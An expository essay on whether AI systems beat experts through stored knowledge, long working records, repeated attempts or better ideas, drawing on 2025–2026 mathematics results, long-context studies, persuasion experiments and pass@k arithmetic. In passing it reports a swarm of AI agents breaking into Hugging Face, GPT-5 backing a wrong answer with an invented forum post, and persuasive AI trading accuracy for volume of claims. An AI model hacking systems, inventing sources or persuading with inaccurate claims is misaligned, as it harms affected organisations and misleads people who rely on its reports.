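# Memory, persistence and insight: how to describe what AI does when it succeeds at hard tasks

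## The claim that AI wins by memory and persistence

An AI system can beat human experts at a hard task without being smarter than they are. It may draw on more knowledge, keep track of more of the work at once, or try more often and for longer. It may also have had a better idea. People who agree on what a system did often disagree about which of these explanations is right, and the answer affects what we should expect the system to do next.

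The results under dispute are large. In November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's language model, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026) that the computer-checked proof ran to 17.4 million lines and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report in *From AGI to ASI*, published by Google DeepMind, that AI moved a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. Braverman (2026) writes in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists have met such results with a mix of fascination and unease.

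A newspaper reader who sees a result like this wants to know whether the machine was smarter than the experts, but the length of the proof doesn't settle that. No person could keep 17.4 million lines in view, which suggests that the machine succeeded through memory and stamina. However, more than 99 per cent of those lines turned out to be unnecessary, and the rest might depend on one good idea or on thousands of small ones.

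### Models, agents and verifiers

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. The program writes an answer, a proof or another program by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation on the longer text.

Training gives the model its abilities. Developers run a huge amount of text through it and gradually adjust its billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit that text. Later they adjust the numbers further to favour outputs that pass tests or that human judges prefer. These numbers hold everything the model has kept from its training, and they do not change in ordinary use.

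The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time: the question, any documents the user supplies, and whatever the model has written so far. The model may recall a theorem that appeared many times in its training text without prompting, but it can use the result of a calculation from five minutes ago only if that result is still in the window.

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. The model writes a command, a tool such as a search engine or a programming environment carries it out, and the result goes back into the window before the model writes again. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that runs its code, reads the failures and edits the code in response. Long jobs can overflow the window, so many agents also save notes, intermediate results and failed approaches in files.

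A verifier is any reliable way to check whether a candidate solution works, such as a test program or a proof checker. In much of the recent mathematics, the verifier is Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems by trial and error inside Lean, which, in the words of *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), "decides whether a proof is a proof". A verifier makes repeated attempts more useful because a system can generate ten thousand candidates and keep only those that pass, without a person having to read them all. Computer scientists call this process search.

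### Out-remembering

The most direct statement of the memory claim is an essay rather than a study. *AI Isn’t Outthinking Mathematicians. It’s Out-Remembering Them* (Piffer, 2026) starts from human working memory, the mental system that holds a small amount of information for a short time while a person works with it. When someone multiplies two three-digit numbers in their head, each operation is easy, but the partial results are hard to remember. Writing them on paper removes the difficulty, and nobody thinks the paper has made the person more intelligent. Experts partly get around the limit by "chunking", or treating a familiar pattern of symbols as one object, but this only compresses the information and doesn't remove the limit.

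A language model works under a much looser limit. Its context window can hold the problem statement, hundreds of intermediate equations, the definitions and several abandoned approaches at once. Piffer argues that some of what looks like superior reasoning may therefore come from the removal of a bottleneck that holds people back. The essay supports this with research on children, in which working memory predicted mathematical performance even after the researchers controlled for IQ. Piffer extends this finding to machines by analogy and ran no experiment on a model to test it.

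The title also claims more than the essay does. It denies that AI is outthinking anyone, but Piffer grants that better reasoning strategies may contribute and claims only that memory explains "some" of the performance. Piffer likens the context window to a gigantic external notebook with an imperfect system for finding things in it. Models overlook relevant lines and lose track of details, so they can't make good use of the full context length that companies advertise. They are also worse than people at silently holding a number and changing it, and they have to write out most of their reasoning, so the text becomes part of how they reason.

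The essay's most striking contrast is between a model and an *unaided* human who struggles to keep five unfamiliar conditions in mind. But research mathematicians have paper, colleagues, libraries and software, so the model's advantage in memory over them is smaller, though probably still considerable. The essay touches on this difficulty but does not press it.

Other writers attribute the advantage more to what the model has stored than to what it can keep in view. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think language models contain what Farrell calls "frozen written knowledge" in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion* (2026). In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (2026), Shalizi and Farrell place themselves between enthusiasts who expect a machine god and sceptics who see "stochastic parrots". They think that stored culture can do quite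 new things once an agent acts on it. The advantage is clear in the narrower case of mathematical literature. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes language models as unrivalled at searching and combining what mathematicians have written on any topic, however obscure.

A solver out-remembers a rival when it succeeds because it can draw on more stored knowledge or keep track of more of the work at once.

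### Out-persisting

The persistence claim reached many readers through Nate Silver, the election forecaster, who writes a lot of code for statistical models and now does much of it with AI agents. His September 2026 essay, "We're not ready for superpersistent...", describes progress as a series of jumps, with one when reasoning models arrived in late 2024 and early 2025 and another in the winter of 2025–26. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes Silver's view that the newest changes "have had less to do with intelligence and more with persistence". This is one attentive user's observation, and it concerns only the latest changes. Silver does not describe the earlier jumps as mere persistence, since in those jumps models suddenly did well at things they had been getting wrong.

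*Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026) describes how a "swarm" of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software engineering, considered the agents remarkably intelligent but distinguished by being "super-persistent". Fowler concluded that anyone who designs guards against AI should plan for super-persistence as much as for super-intelligence.

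Neither of them treats persistence as a reason to worry less about AI. In late November, Silver (2026) called it insane that the leading laboratories were racing toward superintelligence without a confident plan to control it.

One of Silver's own examples shows how hard the distinction is to draw. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, began with more or less random moves and came to surpass human players by playing millions of games against itself. That is persistence on an inhuman scale, but all of it happened in training. In a new game, the finished program chooses better moves than a human champion, and a spectator who knew nothing of its history would say that it played with more understanding. Because earlier effort can improve later play in this way, anyone who says that a system out-persisted its rival has to specify when it persisted. In the usual sense, a solver out-persists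 a rival when it succeeds because it makes more attempts at the task in hand or works on it longer.

### Tao's "general cleverness"

In December 2025, some months before either essay, the mathematician Terence Tao proposed a term that covers both memory and persistence. Tao doubted that the tools of the time could reach genuine artificial general intelligence, but thought that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming real. Tao used the term to mean the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by "somewhat ad hoc means". These means may rely on chance or brute-force computation, and they may be fallible, uninterpretable, or traceable to similar tricks in the training data. Strict verification makes them useful by filtering out bad attempts at a scale no individual person could manage.

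Tao compares the effect to a magic trick, where the awe fades or turns into technical respect once one learns how the trick works. Cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people, but not in AI tools. The news site The Decoder's article *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* made the proposal sound like a judgment of the industry's honesty. In his milder post, Tao recommends viewing AI as a generator of sometimes clever thoughts because this may be "a more productive perspective" for people who use these tools on hard problems.

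The post predates the proofs of 2026, so it is not a judgement on them. It also leaves open when borrowing a trick shows intelligence, a question that affects every later use of the term "cleverness". Tao does not count a borrowed and adapted trick as the product of true intelligence when an AI system does the borrowing. Yet human mathematicians borrow and adapt tricks all the time, and their colleagues often praise them for seeing that an old trick fits a new problem. The answer must depend on how hard the fit was to see, and the term gives no way to measure that.

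### Bostrom's speed, collective and quality forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between three forms of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014), before language models could do anything of this kind. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines the first as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. By Bostrom's definition, as given on the EA Forum, a collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together do far better than any existing mind or organisation at a wide range of general tasks. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, illustrates the three forms with a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes,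 or bake better cakes. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, calls them "speed, scale, and smarts".

AI can out-persist people through speed or numbers. A fast system fits more steps into the same week, and a large group of copies makes many attempts side by side. Speed is more useful when each step needs the result of the one before it, and numbers are more useful when the work splits into independent pieces. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet: a person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one.

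Members of a true collective also have to build on each other's work, not just make more attempts, and they do not do this automatically. *Superminds Test* (2026) studied MoltBook, a large online society of AI agents, and found that it did not outperform individual frontier models on complex reasoning. Most posts got no response. MoltBook is a loose social network, so the result is weak evidence about agents with a common task and a shared working record, but it is some evidence against the assumption that a thousand copies of an AI think better than one.

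Bostrom's quality form corresponds to outsmarting. His scheme has no separate form for memory, which he lists among the advantages of digital hardware and software. This is one reason the newer words are useful. Genewein and colleagues do list memory separately. Their list of the advantages of digital intelligence includes perfect copying, a working memory far larger than a human's, the capacity to memorise large parts of the internet, and processing speed, which more computation can raise in depth or breadth.

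Bostrom also held that any one of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the others, a conclusion that Wilks (2019) found odd. AlphaGo Zero slightly supports Bostrom's view, since sheer repetition produced quality, though only in one game.

### The four parts of a success

Together, these accounts suggest that success at a hard task depends on four things: what the solver knows, how much of the work it keeps in view, how good each attempt is, and how many attempts it makes. A solver out-remembers a rival by knowing more or keeping more of the work in view, out-persists it by making more or longer attempts, and outsmarts it by having better ideas. An idea can seem brilliant merely because it is unfamiliar, so it helps to define better ideas as those that let a solver succeed in fewer attempts than another solver with the same knowledge. Often the better idea is an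 insight, a new way of seeing a problem that makes its solution much easier to find.

The quality of attempts matters even to a very persistent system, because the number of possible attempts grows so fast with each added step. A problem with ten options at each of thirty steps has 10<sup>30</sup> paths through it, too many for any computer to try one by one. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, described intelligent problem-solving as using information from the task to avoid this explosion. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* recounts their view and adds that the strongest current systems guide their search with learned judgements that nobody can write down as rules. *Diversity of EML-type operators* (2026) argues the opposite, that new knowledge is "always brute-force search in disguise", because an earlier search through possible methods must have found any good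 method that guides the current one. That may be true of where methods come from, but on any given problem, a solver that already has the method still differs from one that has to try everything.

In real cases the four parts mix, as with the unit-distance conjecture in geometry, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians expected the conjecture to be true and tried to prove it, but AI found a counterexample using ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant field. According to *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an expert in that field who had deliberately looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but nobody with that expertise had a reason to look. The claim that an expert would probably have succeeded is a guess, because nobody made the attempt. Breadth of knowledge clearly helped, as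 did a readiness to spend effort in a direction that most people thought hopeless. Using number theory on a question about points in the plane also looks a good deal like insight.

All four parts apply only after someone has posed the problem. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* says that AI systems largely lack the judgement about which problems are worth posing, because the person who writes the prompt supplies it.

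Words like "out-persist" always imply a rival, so a claim that uses them should name the rival and the conditions of the comparison. When AI models did well on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* included the objection that comparing them with the students "isn't entirely fair", since models often generate several solutions and select the strongest. A model that does this has out-persisted a student who hands in a single answer, but not necessarily a team of students who compare drafts.

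Genewein and colleagues raise the same problem for the word "superintelligence" ("compared to which humans?"). They choose to compare it to a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. To beat that group on persistence alone, a system would have to do the equivalent of well over a hundred thousand years of one expert's work.

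## Remembering more: stored knowledge and long working records

People use the word "memory" for three different parts of an AI system. A human competitor lacks some of these parts but has good equivalents of others.

*Stored knowledge* is what a model retains in its internal numbers after training on books, papers, code and web pages. It consists mostly of patterns, with exact copies only of passages that the training text repeats often. The model uses this knowledge without looking anything up, just as a person can name the capital of France from memory. When the model has learned something only weakly, it tends to produce a plausible but wrong answer. It also usually can't identify where a fact came from.

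*Fetched documents* are pages that an agent finds during the task and copies into its context window. Because the model has the exact wording, it can check a claim against the source. This method fails when the search misses the right page, the page is wrong, or the model misreads it.

The *working record* is what the system has produced while working on a task, such as calculations, tool results and failed approaches, whether in the context window or in saved files. The model can overlook a line in it, rely on a line it has since corrected, or lose information when it shortens the record to save space.

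Research mathematicians have libraries and notebooks too, so a language model's advantage over them is easiest to see in stored knowledge, because no person remembers most of the published literature.

### What a model of 2025 had stored

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 reasoning traces from o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken. A reasoning trace is the raw text a model writes while working toward an answer. The problems came from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions whose answers a program can check. Thirteen of the 29 traces ended in a correct answer.

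The mathematicians who read the traces all agreed that the model knew an enormous amount. They also found that it did more than recite. Some question writers had deliberately hidden which technique a problem needed, so a lookup keyed to the words of the question would not have found the right theorems, but the model often could. In about two thirds of the traces, the mathematicians gave it at least three points out of five for bringing in relevant results.

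The recall was sloppy, though. About three quarters of the traces contained hallucinations, meaning invented or garbled facts. The model could often name a formula but not reproduce it, and it tried to open web pages that did not exist. One of the mathematicians pointed out that better access to documents would have fixed some of this. Most of them also complained that the model lacked ideas, which better access would not have fixed. One compared it to a keen graduate student who has read widely and can drop names but hasn't absorbed the material. Another watched it run through a handful of favourite ideas and then make no further progress.

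This evidence suggests that o3-mini-high succeeded mainly by remembering more, and that when it failed, a lack of knowledge was rarely the main reason. But the evidence is thin, because OpenAI ran the model and supplied the traces, there were only 29 of them, and what a model writes may not match the computation that produced its answer.

### The Erdős problems of October 2025

That October, people mistook remembering for discovery. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems across more than 1,500 papers, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of them. At the end of the month, 685 of the list's 1,105 entries were marked "open", which means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

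eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that the mathematician Mark Sellke first announced what OpenAI's GPT-5 had found on ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, which made a literature search sound like a series of discoveries. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reports that Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it embarrassing, and the post disappeared.

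GPT-5 had still done something hard. Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney describe it in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They gave the model a link to each problem, or a screenshot, and told it to search the internet for a solution even though the problem was labeled "open". One problem came from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, any of which might have held the answer, and GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first query. The solution to another was in a paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem and uses different vocabulary for the same idea. A third solution was a side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in German. In a fourth case, the paper proved something slightly different from what Erdős had asked, and GPT-5 supplied the short missing step unprompted.

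Here the AI remembered more than people did, using documents that anyone could have opened. Its advantage came from reading so much of the literature and recognising a match even when the wording differed.

Unlike fetched documents, stored knowledge arrives without a source, which can mislead people. In the same volume, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. The question was how many checks a code needs to exclude a certain family of patterns, one for each group of points in a network of *n* points. GPT-5 first gave a wrong answer, supported by faulty arguments and an invented forum post. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant proof that the code needs at least about *n*/2 checks. They were delighted until they learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier.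 They concluded that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced the proof without recognising where it came from.

They may well be right, but on other attempts the model set the problem up correctly and then derived weaker results, which would be odd if it had memorized the whole proof. A partly remembered idea combined with some real reasoning would explain this at least as well. We can't tell which explanation is right from the output alone, so researchers have devised tests for contamination, the presence of answers in the training data.

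Since then, mathematicians have searched the literature harder before crediting an AI system with a discovery. Bloom, Terence Tao and others began to post failed searches on the website, as weak evidence that no solution has been published. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved several more Erdős problems. One of them, number 397, was a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). For number 728, a forum participant called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to supposedly new results, found none, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). But it was a minor problem, and known methods were enough to solve it.

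Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia later went through 700 problems listed as "open". *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the agent dealt with 13 of them. Eight already had solutions in the literature, and five solutions appeared to be new (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* credits it with four). The agent found more existing solutions than it produced new ones, but 13/700 is not a success rate, because it counts both kinds together and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were really open.

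### Working memory and the context window

Piffer's essay is about the working record rather than stored knowledge. It cites studies of children, including Alloway and Alloway (2010), which tested its subjects at age five and again six years later. Working memory predicted their later literacy and numeracy better than the study's IQ measure did. Blankenship and colleagues (2015) found that working memory explained differences in calculation and mathematical fluency after they controlled for IQ and age. A meta-analysis by Friso-van den Bos and colleagues (2013) found a consistent link between working memory and mathematics across primary-school studies, though its strength varied with the task.

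These studies support a claim about people, though Piffer adds that working memory and intelligence overlap and that statistics cannot fully separate them.

The studies show very little about machines. They compare children whose capacities differ by a few items, and nobody can infer from that what a thousandfold increase would do. They are also correlational, and Piffer concedes that training people's working memory may not make them much better at mathematics. Worse for the analogy, they measure the ability to hold and change information, and Piffer lists doing this silently as a weakness of language models.

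Scratch paper is a closer comparison for a model's long working record. A person who works on paper may still copy the wrong line. Experts make this mistake less often, partly because chunking helps them see which parts of their notes matter. A language model has to find the relevant line in some other way.

It does so through a mechanism called attention. When the model writes its next token, attention gives each earlier piece of text a relevance score and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. If the needed line has the score *s*\* and the other pieces have scores *s*<sub>j</sub>, the needed line's share is

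$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

If a thousand irrelevant pieces each score ten points lower than the needed line, together they reduce its share only to about 96 per cent. A single other line that scored as high as the needed one would cut its share to about half.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether models behave this way. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked five small open models for the code. Padding the text with random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence barely reduced accuracy. One model answered correctly at least 96 per cent of the time in texts of 32,000 tokens. When the padding was similar sentences about secret codes, that model's accuracy on long texts fell to between 11 and 21 per cent. In shorter texts, where Liu could separate the causes, nearly all the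 loss of accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the river itself.

That result is less serious than it sounds, because a human reader would also have to guess if a text gave two codes for the river and marked neither as correct. It still matters for working records, which are full of superseded values and abandoned approaches. An agent that keeps a wrong lemma next to its correction, and labels neither, creates this kind of conflict for itself. Liu's models were tiny by current standards, and looking up a number is much easier than following a proof.

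Large models also lose details. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts from 8,000 to a million tokens long. Overall scores were on average 24 per cent lower when the test covered the whole range than when it stopped at 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5 per cent, and the worst model lost 60.5 per cent. Part of the average drop occurred because models with shorter context windows saw only a truncated text. The losses also differed by ability. GPT-5.2's retrieval score, in a test with eight targets in the text, fell from 88 to 47, while its score for learning a task from examples was still 98.

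Models also stop too early on long tasks. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) studied four leading models on long searches and found that they gave up, or settled for a wrong answer they were unsure of, long before the context window was full. Methods that kept the record shorter helped mainly by getting the models to keep exploring.

Shortening the record had the opposite effect on chains of decisions. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks of increasing length in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Each time the length doubled, the odds of success fell to about 64 per cent of their previous value, or to about half with a shortened record. Useless padding also lowered performance, but it did not make the decline with length steeper. These results are compatible with the search experiments if an agent can search well after forgetting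 most of what it has read, but needs to know what it did at every earlier step to continue a chain of decisions.

This is better evidence for Piffer's claim than the research on children. The agent did worse when the experimenters removed part of the record, so the record had helped it. How much advantage the record gives the agent over people is still unknown, because the experiment compared the agent only with a version of itself that had less memory.

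### Persuasion at human speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against humans in persuasion, rather than mathematics, and then removed part of the AI's advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

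The AI persuaders were leading models of 2025 and early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to rely on information. They beat every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
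| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had good reason to try, since they chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

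The researchers suspected that the AI won because it could write so much so quickly. A debater wrote 54 words per reply in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In their second experiment, they first tried to narrow the gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. When the researchers then held the AI to the debaters' typical speed and message length, the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

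Because it wrote fewer words, the slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in their effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, it made no significant difference whether the persuader was human or AI.

The effect of coaching complicates this explanation. It raised the debaters' output by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 per cent, to four or five in all. The slowed AI therefore still made more than twice as many claims as the debaters but did only as well. The debaters seem to have got more out of each claim, perhaps by choosing or explaining their claims better.

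The experiment supports the idea that the AI's lead came from remembering more, but it doesn't separate memory from speed. The researchers capped the length and pace of the messages together, so we can't tell how much of the lead came from knowing 37 relevant facts and how much from being able to type them in time. Even when slowed, the AI argued well enough to tie with coached champions.

The group had seen the same pattern a year earlier. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people each talk to one of 19 models, and randomly varied the strategy the model was told to use. Models told to supply information were 27 per cent more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Moral reframing did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Each additional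 claim was associated with a rise in persuasion of about 0.3 points. However, the researchers varied the strategy, not the number of claims, so something else about those conversations may explain part of the rise.

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who thinks this is good news for human reasonableness because facts are what persuade people. The data only partly support him. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants responded to claims that looked factual, and could barely tell whether their partner was making things up.

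Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

### Large models as a cultural technology

A model that wins arguments by supplying recorded facts fits a broader theory. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that large models belong with writing, print, libraries and markets, which let people use what other people have found out. They think it is a mistake to see the models mainly as intelligent agents. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. Print and markets transformed societies, so the comparison does not play AI down.

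The argument rests on the difference between passing on knowledge and discovering it. People and other animals perceive a changing world, build and revise models of it, and set themselves new goals. A language model estimates which words are likely to follow others, using text that people wrote, and so contains a compressed and imperfect copy of what they learned. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2025), Shalizi more bluntly calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". On his account, they can answer new questions because training teaches them which differences to ignore, so a new question gets the sort of answer that followed similar questions in the training text.

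A model should therefore be most accurate on what is common in its training data and least accurate on what is rare or absent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, Farrell and Shalizi attribute this to a statistical trade-off, in which good average performance means worse performance in unusual cases. They add that a model's output may not show when a case is unfamiliar. The description fits o3-mini-high very well, since it has broad knowledge but garbles formulas and has few ideas.

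It fits the mathematics of 2026 less well. A proof that nobody has written before is far from the common cases, and AI systems have now produced many, including the counterexample to the unit-distance conjecture. This may be partly because models no longer learn only from what people have recorded. AlphaProof learned from its own attempts in Lean, and developers now train general models on tasks with automatic tests.

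Farrell and colleagues allow for more novelty than the comparison with a library suggests. They grant that large models could reveal patterns "invisible to any particular human" and connections between fields that nobody has noticed. James Evans, one of the four, has since gone much further. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), which he co-wrote, says the explosion is already here, partly in the "society of thought" inside every reasoning model.

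### Combining distant facts

A library can contain two facts but not the connection between them. A collection of 100,000 theorems has about five billion pairs, and hardly any have appeared together in print. Picking out a pair that solves a problem takes more than retrieval, even when both theorems come from memory.

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes several cases with Google's Gemini models. One involved an open question about Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The model turned a question about a finite set of vectors into one about continuous distributions on a sphere, where tools from a different branch of mathematics apply. Those tools were already in the literature, but presumably nobody had published their use on this question, since it was still open. These cases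 are selected successes, so a fair judgement would also need to count the far-fetched analogies that led nowhere.

An experiment by the statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy, described in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, makes simple retrieval an even less likely explanation. In August 2025 Zhivotovskiy and colleagues had an unpublished theorem from work on statistical estimation. Roughly, it guarantees that for certain sets of points, however large, a small selection can stand in for all the rest, up to a fixed factor in every coordinate. Zhivotovskiy gave GPT-5 the theorem and asked what similar results existed. The model pointed to a paper from 2000 about decisions with several competing goals, such as cost and speed, where one wants a short list of options that no other option beats by much. The two results rest on nearly the same idea, though they look unrelated, and the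 mathematicians used the link to extend their theorem. No document could have connected them, because the theorem was not yet public.

Breadth of knowledge still makes such connections much easier to find. In the same volume, the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes asking GPT-5 whether a set of functions had a property called compactness. GPT-5 produced a proof in 22 seconds, using a lemma he had never heard of, and he thought this had saved him between one and three hours of work. Gowers remarks that a problem that is easy for a specialist can be hard for another mathematician merely because they don't know the tricks of the field. Much of what looks like intuition in experts may likewise be recognition of things they already know.

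One could test whether a combination came from memory or from a better idea by giving a mathematician the problem and the theorem from the distant field. If the mathematician connects them within an hour, the model's advantage was mostly its greater knowledge. If connecting them takes months, the model also had a better idea.

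## Trying more: repeated attempts and long runs

A solver that knows no more than its rivals can still beat them by trying more. It can make many independent attempts, like a hundred people who each spend an hour on the same puzzle without talking to one another. Or it can make one long effort that builds on its own partial results, like one person who spends a hundred hours on the puzzle and keeps notes. Both take a hundred hours of work, but the first suits a puzzle that one lucky guess can solve, and the second suits a puzzle with fifty steps.

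### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and in every other case at least one succeeds:

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and reaches 99 per cent after 459. A solver that fails on almost every attempt can therefore look nearly infallible if it tries often enough and nobody counts the failures.

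A solver with a chance *p* = 2 per cent of succeeding on each attempt needs only 50 attempts to reach a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. When *p* is small, this overall success rate depends almost entirely on the product of *p* and the number of attempts, *n*, so doubling *p* raises it about as much as doubling *n*. If two solvers know the same things and reach the same overall rate, the one that needed fewer attempts was smarter, but someone who hears only the final rate can't tell which one that was without also knowing the number of attempts.

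Researchers report such results as pass@k, the share of problems that a system solves at least once in *k* attempts. They usually run more than *k* attempts and calculate how often a random selection of *k* of them would have contained a success. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the standard estimate for a problem on which *c* of *n* attempts succeeded:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

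The fraction is the share of possible selections of *k* attempts that contain only failures. If 3 of 100 attempts succeeded, pass@1 is 3 per cent and pass@10 is about 27 per cent. The researchers then average pass@*k* over all the problems.

### When more attempts stop helping

So far every problem has had the same *p*. Real problem sets mix easy problems with hopeless ones, and this changes the result a great deal. Suppose that a system has a 2 per cent chance per attempt on half of the problems and no chance at all on the rest:

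| Chance of success per attempt | Solved after 50 attempts | After 100 | After 459 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every problem | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 2% on every problem | 64% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 2% on half the problems, 0 on the others | 32% | 43% | just under 50% |

On the mixed set, 100 attempts solve 43 per cent of the problems, and no number of attempts solves more than half. But a test with one attempt per problem would give the same result for this set and the uniform set in the first row, because the average chance of success is 1 per cent in both.

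More attempts per problem would help to tell the two apart, but *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) argues that some ambiguity would always remain. A test with *n* attempts per problem determines only *n* facts about how the chances of success vary across problems, starting with their average, no matter how many problems it includes. Anyone who forecasts the result of 10,000 attempts from a test with 100 has to assume something the test did not measure about the hardest problems.

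A hundred failures in a row don't show that a system can't solve a problem, because a system with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt would fail all hundred attempts 37 per cent of the time. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* also says that successes nobody has seen "may be rare rather than impossible".

The best-known study of repeated attempts is *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024). In one experiment, an open model tried to fix real software bugs, and test programs checked each repair. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250. At the time, the best single-attempt system fixed 43 per cent, so a weaker model had overtaken a stronger one by making more attempts. These models are long out of date, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same for newer ones.

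The study also found that the share of solved problems rose smoothly but ever more slowly over thousands of attempts. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* recounts Schaeffer and colleagues' 2025 explanation that progress across a whole set is slower because many problems have a tiny chance of success, and these make up most of what remains once the easier ones are solved. In a simple case, where the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after *n* attempts is 1/(*n* + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10 per cent unsolved and 99 leave 1 per cent.

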